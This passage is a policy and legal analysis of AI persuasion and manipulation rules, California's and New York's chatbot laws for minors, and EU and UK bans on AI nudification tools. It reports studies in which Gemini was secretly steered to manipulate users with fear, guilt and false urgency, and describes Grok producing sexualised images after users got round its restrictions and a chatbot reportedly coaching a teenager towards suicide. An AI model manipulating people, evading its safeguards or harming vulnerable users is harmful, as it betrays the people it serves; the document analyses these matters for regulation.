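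The study measured the two harms separately, using 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Two thirds of them discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining participants read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The researchers recorded changes in belief, as well as choices such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, as a proxy for outcome harm. To measure process harm, they used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

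Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. Manipulative instructions did make participants more likely to strengthen an existing preference about investments and to reverse one about supplements. India's results differed from those of the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

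Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and vilifying other groups with more. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting.

The study had no openly persuasive chatbot for comparison, a gap that matters for legislators. Both versions of the chatbot concealed their goal, although the researchers' own definition of rational persuasion includes being open about it. The cards are a poor substitute because people can't question them as they can a chatbot. Because the measure of changed beliefs and actions may therefore reflect either rational persuasion or manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy".

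A test could fill this gap by comparing a manipulative chatbot with an honest one that announced its aim, and measuring how much extra influence the manipulative techniques added. Evidence suggests that this extra influence is often small. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. A legal threshold based on extra influence might therefore cover few models, while one based on total influence would cover models that persuade honestly.

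### The overlap with teaching, counselling and sales

In one experiment from the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants had a conversation and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. The model would need the same skill to raise money for a fraudster's sham charity, but the charity would not exist and the claims about it would be false.

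Teachers and counsellors also try to change what people believe and do. A tutor who corrects a misconception picks the evidence most likely to convince a particular pupil, and a counsellor helps a client make a definite plan to drink less. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI well above the canvassers at prompting them to make definite plans. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, earlier research found that chatbots can lead people to adopt conspiracy beliefs or reject them. Nobody has shown how to remove one of these abilities and keep the other.

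Sales is the hardest case because even lawful selling aims to benefit the seller. The insurer in the earlier example could use a chatbot to explain funeral cover accurately, answer objections and suggest a suitable policy. Selling an unnecessary policy would take the same fluency and attention to the customer's worries. A capability ban strict enough to prevent that would probably also prevent the sale of suitable policies.

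### Measuring deception or harm instead

Supporters of a capability ban can reply that the law need not forbid persuasiveness, because testers can measure deception and harm separately. This is partly right for deception. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts.

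The gap between 62% and 78% came from a change of prompt, so it reflects how a model behaves under certain instructions more than what it can do. Almost any competent language model can state a falsehood when told to, so a ban on models "capable of deception" would cover nearly all of them. Inaccuracy is also a poor measure of deception, because a model can mislead people with true facts by leaving out important ones.

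An auditor can't rely on users to notice false claims either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Checking the claims directly is more useful. An authority could sample a deployed insurance chatbot's conversations and count false statements about price or cover. That count would be good evidence under a use ban or a conditional ban.

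Harm is harder to test before release, because researchers can't ethically cause the serious harm needed to trigger the EU's ban. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented funds and supplements, and explained the deception to participants afterwards. They argue that small losses in an experiment can indicate larger risks. Such losses are a reasonable warning sign, but whether a shift in belief hurts someone depends on what they were persuaded to do and how much loss they could bear, and a tester who has only the model doesn't know either of these.

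Testers can also measure whether a model attempts harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted it on uncontroversially harmful topics, while Google's Gemini had become worse. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested had attempted it in about a quarter of such cases. Developers can evidently reduce these attempts within months, without any sign that their models have become less persuasive. This kind of test suits a conditional ban because it tests the safeguard rather than the ability to persuade.

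### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability to test for before release. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety policy, alongside levels for weapons and cyberattacks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level remains in version 3.1 of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which the company's website still listed as the latest in late July 2026. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm as a result.

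The company includes manipulation because people could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. It calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It also recommends less costly protection against model theft than for some other dangerous capabilities. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

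The company could still release a model that reached the level, but it would first have to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would then decide whether to approve the release. In effect, this is a conditional ban that the company applies to itself. The company may consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, which could make a release easier to justify.

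Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study with 610 participants. Some read cards, while others talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models changed more beliefs and actions than the cards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that the new model had not come near the threshold.

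Because the framework concerns capabilities, the company bases this decision on outcomes, mainly how much people's beliefs and actions change. An honest model and a manipulative one with equal influence would therefore score the same. The framework doesn't specify how many points of opinion change count as "substantial". Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models whose combined results beat the human experts in the 2026 experiments, so Google DeepMind's level must require far more than expert persuasiveness.

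An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses harmful manipulation at length, but its chapter on misuse safeguards has separate sections only for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical and similar weapons.

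### OpenAI's usage rules

OpenAI, by contrast, listed persuasion among four categories of risk to track in the first version of its safety policy, from late 2023, but dropped it from the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. When announcing the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

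OpenAI's new framework covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The experiments show that persuasion is measurable. It fits the last criterion less well, because most of a conversation's effect on opinion wears off within months. But the consequences, such as a lost election or an emptied savings account, can last longer than the change of mind that caused them.

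Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage restrictions. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, which covers risks it is still learning to assess. This objection has some force because usage rules don't require a developer to find out how persuasive a new model is before release, and without that information it is harder to decide how strict the rules should be.

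OpenAI's approach avoids having to define a manipulative model, and it allows tutoring and fundraising while restricting a political campaign that uses the same skill. However, the measures it named in 2025 concentrate on politics. The limits on campaigning and lobbying would not cover the funeral insurer, so OpenAI would have to catch it through the Model Spec or a misuse investigation. Neither usage rules nor Google DeepMind's threshold protects against somebody who adds a reward model to a small open-weight model on their own computer.

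## California's vetoed bill on chatbots "capable of" harming children

In 2025, California's legislature passed a capability ban on conversational AI called the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act (Assembly Bill 1064). The bill would have forbidden companies to offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harm. The Senate approved it by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October.

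### What the bill covered

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The definition excludes customer service bots, tools designed and marketed solely for productivity, research or technical help, and systems that a business uses only internally.

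The first harm on the list is encouraging a child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating. The list also includes offering therapy without professional supervision or discouraging a child from seeking help, encouraging a child to hurt others or break the law, and having sexually explicit interactions. The remaining two harms are putting validation of the user's beliefs above accuracy or the child's safety, and putting engagement above the safeguards against the other five.

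The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or the child's parent, could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. These claims would have been against the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. A company that built its chatbot on another developer's model would therefore have been liable for the finished product.

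### How the text narrowed

The bill was originally much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes the version that senators heard in July 2025, which also covered several AI practices unrelated to chatbots. That version's definition of a social score closely resembled the EU's.

| Element | Version heard in July | Final version, September |
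|---|---|---|
| Products | Companion chatbots, and systems used to collect children's biometric data, give them social scores, assess their emotions or scrape images of their faces | Companion chatbots only |
| Harms by chatbots | Attempting therapy, causing a harmful attachment, manipulating a child into harmful behaviour | The six harms above |
| Forbidden act | Producing a covered product intended for children, or using one commercially or publicly | Making the chatbot available to a child |
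| Covered products not intended for children | Reasonable steps to keep children away from them | No separate rule |

Amendments on 5 September also removed the whistleblower protections and a restriction on training with children's data, according to a California Legislature floor analysis, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

These changes reduced the number of products the bill covered but brought it closer to a pure capability ban. The July version applied its strictest rule only to products intended for children, which made it partly a purpose ban. A company with a chatbot for adults only had to take reasonable steps to keep children out. In the September version, the company's intention no longer mattered. Until 2027, an operator would have been liable only for users it actually knew were children, and after that for any user it had not reasonably determined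 to be an adult.

### What a company would have had to prove

The final bill makes safety a condition of offering the chatbot to children, so a company would at least have needed evidence that no foreseeable conversation could produce any of the six harms, even though the bill does not assign the burden of proof. It sets no acceptable failure rate and provides no defence for a company that did its best.

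This is very demanding at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose that children have ten million conversations a day with a chatbot, and that one in a million contains a harmful reply. That is an average of ten harmful replies a day. If the failures are independent of each other, a day without any would occur about once in 60 years. The company can be almost certain that some child will receive a harmful reply, even though it cannot predict which one. Safeguards a hundred times better would still let through one every ten days on average. The harm is therefore foreseeable even if it is very rare, and the company's own test results could be the best evidence of that.

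The total number of harmful replies depends on how many conversations take place as well as on the software. A start-up running an identical chatbot for a thousand conversations a day would expect one harmful reply in just under three years. On a strict reading both companies break the rule, but the start-up could argue much more plausibly that it had not foreseen the harm.

The penalty is also uncertain. If each harmful reply were a violation, the larger company would owe $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. But the bill forbids making the chatbot available to a child, so a prosecutor might count children instead. A company with a million young users would then owe $25 billion, even if nearly all of them had received only harmless replies.

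### A narrower reading

A court could have avoided these results by reading "foreseeably" as a standard of reasonable care. On this reading, a chatbot is foreseeably capable of a harm only if a sensible company, after installing good safeguards and testing them, would still see that harm as more than a remote possibility. The bill would then have been a conditional ban.

Parts of the text support this. The sixth harm refers to the "required safety guardrails" against the other five, which suggests that legislators expected operators to comply by adding safeguards. In the bill's findings, they also condemned offering children chatbots that "lack adequate safety protections". Because the rule applied to the chatbot as a product, a filter that stopped harmful replies would have counted in the operator's favour.

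However, the operative clause doesn't mention reasonable measures or adequate safeguards, as the EU's later ban on tools for fake intimate images does. California legislators knew how to write such a standard, because another chatbot bill they passed in the same session required "reasonable measures". The narrow reading is also harder to defend because another of AB 1064's findings states that safeguards work less well in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. An operator that let teenagers talk for hours would have had difficulty arguing that a failure in the fourth hour was unforeseeable.

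A company's lawyers could not have relied on the narrower reading, even though it is possible. Because the company would have risked punitive damages, many would have advised it to exclude children or remove the features that made its product a companion chatbot.

### The veto and the industry's objections

In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom endorsed the bill's goal and called the interactions it targeted abhorrent. But he objected that its restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and judge its output critically, and he promised to work on another bill the next year.

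A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had made a similar argument in more detail. It said that the definition included general-purpose models and that their providers could comply only by excluding everyone under 18, which would deprive students of personalised tutors and translation tools. According to the official analysis, the definition did include general-purpose chatbots, at least those that simulate a sustained relationship. Its example was the version of ChatGPT that, according to a lawsuit, coached 16-year-old Adam Raine towards suicide.

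The coalition's best examples concern the harm of putting validation above accuracy. If a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real, a kind answer may well put the child's beliefs ahead of the facts. Its example about disordered eating is less convincing. The coalition feared liability for giving ordinary weight-loss tips to a child with an undisclosed eating disorder, but sensible advice about healthy eating does not normally encourage anyone to starve. The coalition also claimed that nobody can separate a chatbot from its model, but an operator can give children a version with different instructions, filters and memory settings without retraining the model.

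Those settings offered a way to comply that neither Newsom nor the coalition discussed. Because a companion chatbot had to do all three things in the definition, an operator could have avoided the ban by turning off memory between sessions for minors. Children would have lost personalised chatbots, including tutors that remember last week's mistakes, but they could still have used a general chatbot for homework. "Total ban" therefore overstates what the text required, although cautious companies might still have barred minors entirely. Character.AI, which hosts chatbots with invented personalities, announced a ban on users under 18 about two weeks after the veto, following several lawsuits and with no such law in force.

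The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had told legislators that popular chatbots easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice in its tests, and that these harms resulted from design choices. It blamed the veto on a lobbying campaign by large technology companies. The group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described the bill as setting "fundamental safety requirements" for companies to meet before offering these products to minors. The group's argument is a good one for chatbots that fail often, but a rule requiring reasonable safeguards would cover those too. The capability wording matters mainly for a chatbot that already has good safeguards and still fails occasionally, a case the sponsor's evidence did not address.

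### SB 243, signed the same day

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires chatbot operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users in danger to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

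The ten harmful replies a day would not by themselves violate SB 243. An investigator would check whether the protocol existed, whether the operator followed it and whether the reminders appeared. These facts are easier to establish than what a chatbot cannot do, but an operator could meet several of these duties with a dangerous chatbot. For example, a reminder every three hours does little for a teenager whose chatbot agrees with everything he says.

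SB 243 nevertheless uses capability to decide which products it regulates. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers any system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", with some exceptions. The definition is broad enough to include ChatGPT and Gemini. That breadth is easier to justify than in AB 1064 because, under SB 243, the capability subjects a product to duties but does not make it unlawful.

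### The ballot measures

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI responded in December with a competing measure modelled on SB 243. In January 2026 the two organisations combined their proposals. Redwood City Pulse (2026) reported that the compromise dropped the original measure's ban on minors using chatbots "capable of" erotic or sexually explicit talk.

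The combined measure needed 546,651 signatures to reach the November ballot. Child safety groups and other organisations objected to its content and to OpenAI's part in writing it, and the two sponsors halted the effort. California's legislature then returned to the subject, using the proposal as a starting point.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed the result, Senate Bill 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its authors named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. In the California Senate press release *A Victory for Children*, they describe its liability rules as building on AB 1064. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

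The new law covers most of what AB 1064 covered but changes the standard. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A rule against praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" replaces the clause on validation and accuracy, and it allows a gentle answer about Santa.

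Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and reasonably mitigate them. By default, children's accounts will have no memory across conversations and a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Newsom thus accepted restrictions on personalised chatbots that parents can lift, a year after vetoing a bill that could have led companies to withdraw such chatbots from minors.

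Under Adam's Law, a prosecutor pursuing the operator whose chatbot sends ten harmful replies a day would have to show that the operator failed to take some reasonable measure. That would be difficult if the replies had nothing in common and the operator had tested its filters thoroughly, but the prosecutor would have a strong case if eight of them followed the same kind of role-play request and the operator had known about the pattern for months. Penalties reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages, but the law does not provide for punitive damages.

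The law also gives auditors something more definite to examine. Large operators must obtain an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and normally every two years after that. The auditor's report must describe the operator's safeguards and how they were tested. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Like the EU's guidelines on manipulation, Adam's Law sets no failure rate above which measures stop being reasonable, so auditors and courts will have to work one out. They will also have to allow for the limits of testing, since a few thousand test conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

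### New York's stricter wording

New York instead restricts specific chatbot features. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It builds on the language of AB 1064, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids operators to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors or to users whose age they have not checked. It lists 12 categories, including flattery, sexually explicit content, outputs framed as the chatbot's own opinions, and the use of personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

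This list does not include the words "foreseeably capable", but it does not mention "reasonable measures" either. A feature is unsafe if it produces a listed output "at any point" during an interaction. Read literally, this is as strict as AB 1064, because a single flattering reply in a long conversation would make a feature unsafe. An operator could argue that the law prohibits design features and that an accidental reply is not one. That defence is stronger for a stray sexual remark than for remembering personal details, which a chatbot does only if somebody has built it to.

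The exemptions also depend on capability. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", and the exemption for customer service has the same condition. A company that builds a homework helper on a general-purpose model would have to show that no pupil could get it to discuss a break-up or a football match. Refusals that work most of the time might not be enough, so the company faces much the same problem of proof as under AB 1064. But if it can't show this, it loses only the exemption, and can still serve minors if its product has none of the unsafe features.

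New York's law covers almost any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, a much broader group than the companion chatbots covered by AB 1064. The Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. A very similar objection had persuaded Newsom to veto AB 1064, but Hochul signed New York's bill. Whether companies respond by excluding minors will depend partly on the attorney general, who can issue regulations and decides which violations to pursue.

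## The EU and UK bans on AI tools that make fake intimate images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found they could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to undress that person. Grok posted the altered picture publicly under the original. Users were able to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, counting images of people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised.

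X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues. It still produced sexualised images in most attempts, often after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent.

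Grok is a general chatbot that its developer, xAI, did not sell mainly as a tool for undressing people, so a purpose ban might have missed it. A capability ban would have covered most photorealistic image generators, and a use ban would have reached only the users, who were numerous and often anonymous. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, already had powers to make platforms deal with illegal content, but its guidance on the online safety of women and girls was advisory, as techUK's *grok nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls* points out. The EU and the UK have since brought in rules against the tools themselves.

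### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the European Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57.

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The person must consent to that generation, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not consent to an edited version of it. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent. It applies whether or not the child is identifiable. That matters because generative tools can now produce such material without starting from a photograph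 of any child, as explained in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that receive reports of this material.

Much of the detail is in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals cannot override them. According to recital 12, a depiction is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, however absurd the setting. A convincing nude of a real politician on the moon would count, though not a cartoon of the same politician. Mammograms and anatomical simulations made with the patient's consent remain lawful, as do clothes try-on tools that expose no intimate parts. Brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background is also outside the ban, because neither edit exposes more of the person.

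The recital also excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok showed women in bikinis. A similar picture made today would fall outside point (ba) unless intimate parts were visible through the fabric. The victim may feel just as humiliated, but a ban covering all pictures of people in revealing clothing would have included a lot of fashion and advertising work.

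The policy organisation AlgorithmWatch had asked for such limits during negotiations on the law. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed a ban, partly because sexualised deepfakes have a "silencing effect" that keeps women out of democratic debate. They also wanted legislators to design it carefully so that it did not cover legitimate uses.

### Two ways for a provider to break the EU ban

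Point (ba) prohibits placing on the market "an AI system that generates or manipulates" intimate images, but paragraph 1a of Article 5 prevents it from being read as a capability ban. Paragraph 1a limits the provider's liability to two situations. The first is a straightforward purpose ban, under which the provider breaks the law if the system is intended to generate the forbidden material.

In the second situation, the ban applies only if a system meets three conditions. First, its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" must make the forbidden material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Second, users must be able to get that outcome without significant technical modification. Third, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report.

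Capabilities are therefore part of the test, but a capable system with good safeguards is lawful. Recital 12 states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. This suits the technology, because a model that can draw a convincing human body in any pose or clothing already has most of what it needs to draw a naked one.

California's vetoed AB 1064 also relied on what was foreseeable, but the EU's text requires the outcome to be reproducible as well. Suppose a hosted image generator receives ten million requests a day and produces ten forbidden pictures. If those pictures come from unrelated requests that produce harmless pictures when repeated, the provider can argue that none of the failures is reproducible. If they all come from one phrase that users are sharing on a forum, anybody can reproduce the result, and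 the provider has to fix it.

The word "reproducible" is less clear when a trick works only sometimes. Suppose a prompt gets past the filters in 3% of attempts. A tester who tries it once will most likely conclude that the safeguards hold, but someone who tries it a hundred times has a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. Since a user can easily make extra attempts, an authority ought to count this as reproducible. But Paragraph 1a does not specify a number of attempts, so a provider and an authority could run the same test and disagree about whether the result counts.

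### Which safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards at every stage but does not require any particular one. Providers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, restrict what customers may do, look for signs of abuse and act on complaints. Experiments, more than the law, can show how well refusals and filters work against determined users.

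Measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Installing the same filter as everybody else is therefore not enough if the filter doesn't work. Because the law sets no fixed failure rate, the state of the art also gives an authority a benchmark. If users ask a hosted generator to undress somebody 200,000 times a day, a filter that stops 99.9% of the requests still lets through 200 pictures. The provider has a good defence if nobody can do better, but a poor one if comparable systems let through only two. Providers seldom publish failure rates that an outsider can compare, so an authority would probably have to test several products itself.

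The recital and the article are also somewhat inconsistent. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, while the recital allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital's standard is more realistic, because no filter stops everything. But a court that gave full weight to the article could still find that 200 pictures a day is not reliable prevention, whatever competitors achieve.

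The state of the art also changes, so a filter that was among the best in December 2026 may be well below average two years later. The requirement to correct observed misuse suggests that a provider cannot leave its filter unchanged. For providers that keep control of their systems through a website or platform, the recital suggests monitoring misuse within the limits of privacy law. Corrective measures must be reasonable for the specific system, "including its release and distribution strategy", and the recital gives open-source releases as the example. A developer that has published a system for download cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, but it can improve the next version and warn its users.

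This lightens the duty to correct misuse for developers who have given up control. The recital does not specify whether their duty to prevent misuse also changes. It would be odd if that duty became lighter too, since a developer that cannot repair its safeguards after release has more reason to test them beforehand.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). They complement the existing guidelines on prohibited practices and, like those, will not bind courts. The final version would be most useful if it specified how many attempts make an outcome reproducible and how much work makes a modification significant.

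### Deployers and private users

The rule for deployers is narrower, because a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A marketing agency that edits holiday photographs with a badly protected image generator does not break the ban, even if the tool accidentally produces a nude. The generator's provider may still be breaking the law. If an employee works around the filters to make a fake nude of a colleague, the agency is not protected by the provider's safeguards, though the provider may be.

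Paragraph 1a restricts the ban on use to deployers, and private users are not deployers, so Stanciuc's claim that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose seems too broad. A teenager at home who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, or a man who makes one of a former partner, is therefore unlikely to break the AI Act. People like these are probably the most common users of nudification apps. Criminal law, which the regulation expressly leaves in place, may apply to them instead, but it varies from country to country.

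In England and Wales, sections 66E and 66F of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 make it a crime to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another adult, or to ask for one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. According to the online safety charity SWGfL, the offences took effect on 6 February 2026, and Scotland and Northern Ireland are still considering similar laws. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that many jurisdictions criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes and that a smaller but growing number also criminalise making them. South Korea goes further than most, with prison terms of up to seven years for making them and up to three for possessing or watching them.

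A victim may never learn who made the picture, or that it exists, which weakens use bans like these. The case for also acting against suppliers is that one app can serve a very large number of offenders.

### Section 66I and the reasonable person

The UK's supply offence, section 66I of the same Act, was added by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and has been in force since 29 June 2026. A person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". According to the law firm Kangs Solicitors, a purported intimate image is one that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. English law counts some pictures of people in underwear as intimate, so the offence covers somewhat more of the kind of image that Grok produced than the EU's ban does.

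Although "for use as" sounds like a purpose ban, a supplier cannot easily escape section 66I by claiming an innocent purpose. The test is whether a reasonable person, having regard to all the circumstances, would consider that the supplier made or supplied the thing for that use. The prosecution does not need an admission from the developer about what the app is for. It can rely on the app's name, its advertisements, its before-and-after pictures, or a price list with an extra charge for removing underwear.

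A defendant who meets this description can still avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. This standard is stricter than the EU's because it requires all reasonable steps, not just adequate ones, and places the burden of proof on the defendant. Consent appears only in this defence, so a company that sells a generator of nude images to couples who both agree commits the offence unless it can show that it took those steps. The EU rules have a similar practical effect because, under recital 12, a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

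The penalty is up to three years in prison, whereas only the lower criminal courts can try the offence of creating a fake intimate image, as Bailie notes. Directors and managers who consented to their company's offence are personally liable. This may deter people who would treat a fine as a business expense.

In October the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, issued guidance to police forces, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, so it does not change the offence. The Home Office summarises the new offences as covering "nudification tools", a label that fits dedicated apps much better than general image models. The Act does not exempt general tools, so whether one falls under section 66I depends on what a reasonable person would think and the circumstances of its supply.

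### Section 46A and images of children

A separate offence, section 46A, covers generators of child sexual abuse images. It is also in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but still had no start date in late July 2026. It will be a crime to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years.

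Section 46A is harsher than section 66I on people who possess or supply specialised tools. Keeping one on a computer is an offence, and having taken all reasonable steps is not a defence. A person charged with possessing or supplying a tool can defend themselves only by proving that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was, or by using a narrower defence, such as having received it unrequested and not kept it for long.

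The UK offence is probably more lenient than the EU ban for developers of general models. Section 46A has no reasonable-person test, and a general image model is not "made or adapted" for abuse images just because someone can obtain them from it. The EU's point (bb) does apply to such a model if its safeguards are inadequate. So for abuse images, the UK's new offence is mainly a purpose ban, while the EU's ban is partly conditional on safeguards. The UK may have less need of a conditional ban because it already punishes making and possessing the images, but those offences mostly apply to users.

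Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has interpreted similar wording. In 2007 Germany made it a crime to prepare certain hacking offences by producing or supplying computer programs whose purpose is to commit them. A manager at a security company, a university teacher and another computer user complained to the court that the tools they used to test networks would become illegal. In May 2009 the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because it did not think the law put them at risk. It held that the law does not cover a program just because it is suitable, or even particularly suitable, for crime. Somebody must have developed or altered the program intending it to be used for crime, and there must be outward signs of that intention, for example in the program's design or advertising by its maker. English courts are not bound by this ruling, but its reasoning fits "made or adapted"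 well. It would protect the developer of a general image model but not someone who trained a copy of it on abuse images, since the choice of training data is outward evidence of the purpose.

### Three products under both laws

Three hypothetical products illustrate the differences. One company runs an app that digitally undresses people in photographs customers upload. A second offers a general image generator on its own servers. A third publishes a general image model for download. Someone outside the company then trains that model further on pornography so that it undresses people on request, and distributes the modified version.

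| Product and supplier | EU ban | UK section 66I | UK section 46A, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | Breach because of its purpose | Offence, unless the supplier took all reasonable steps | Offence if made or adapted for images of children |
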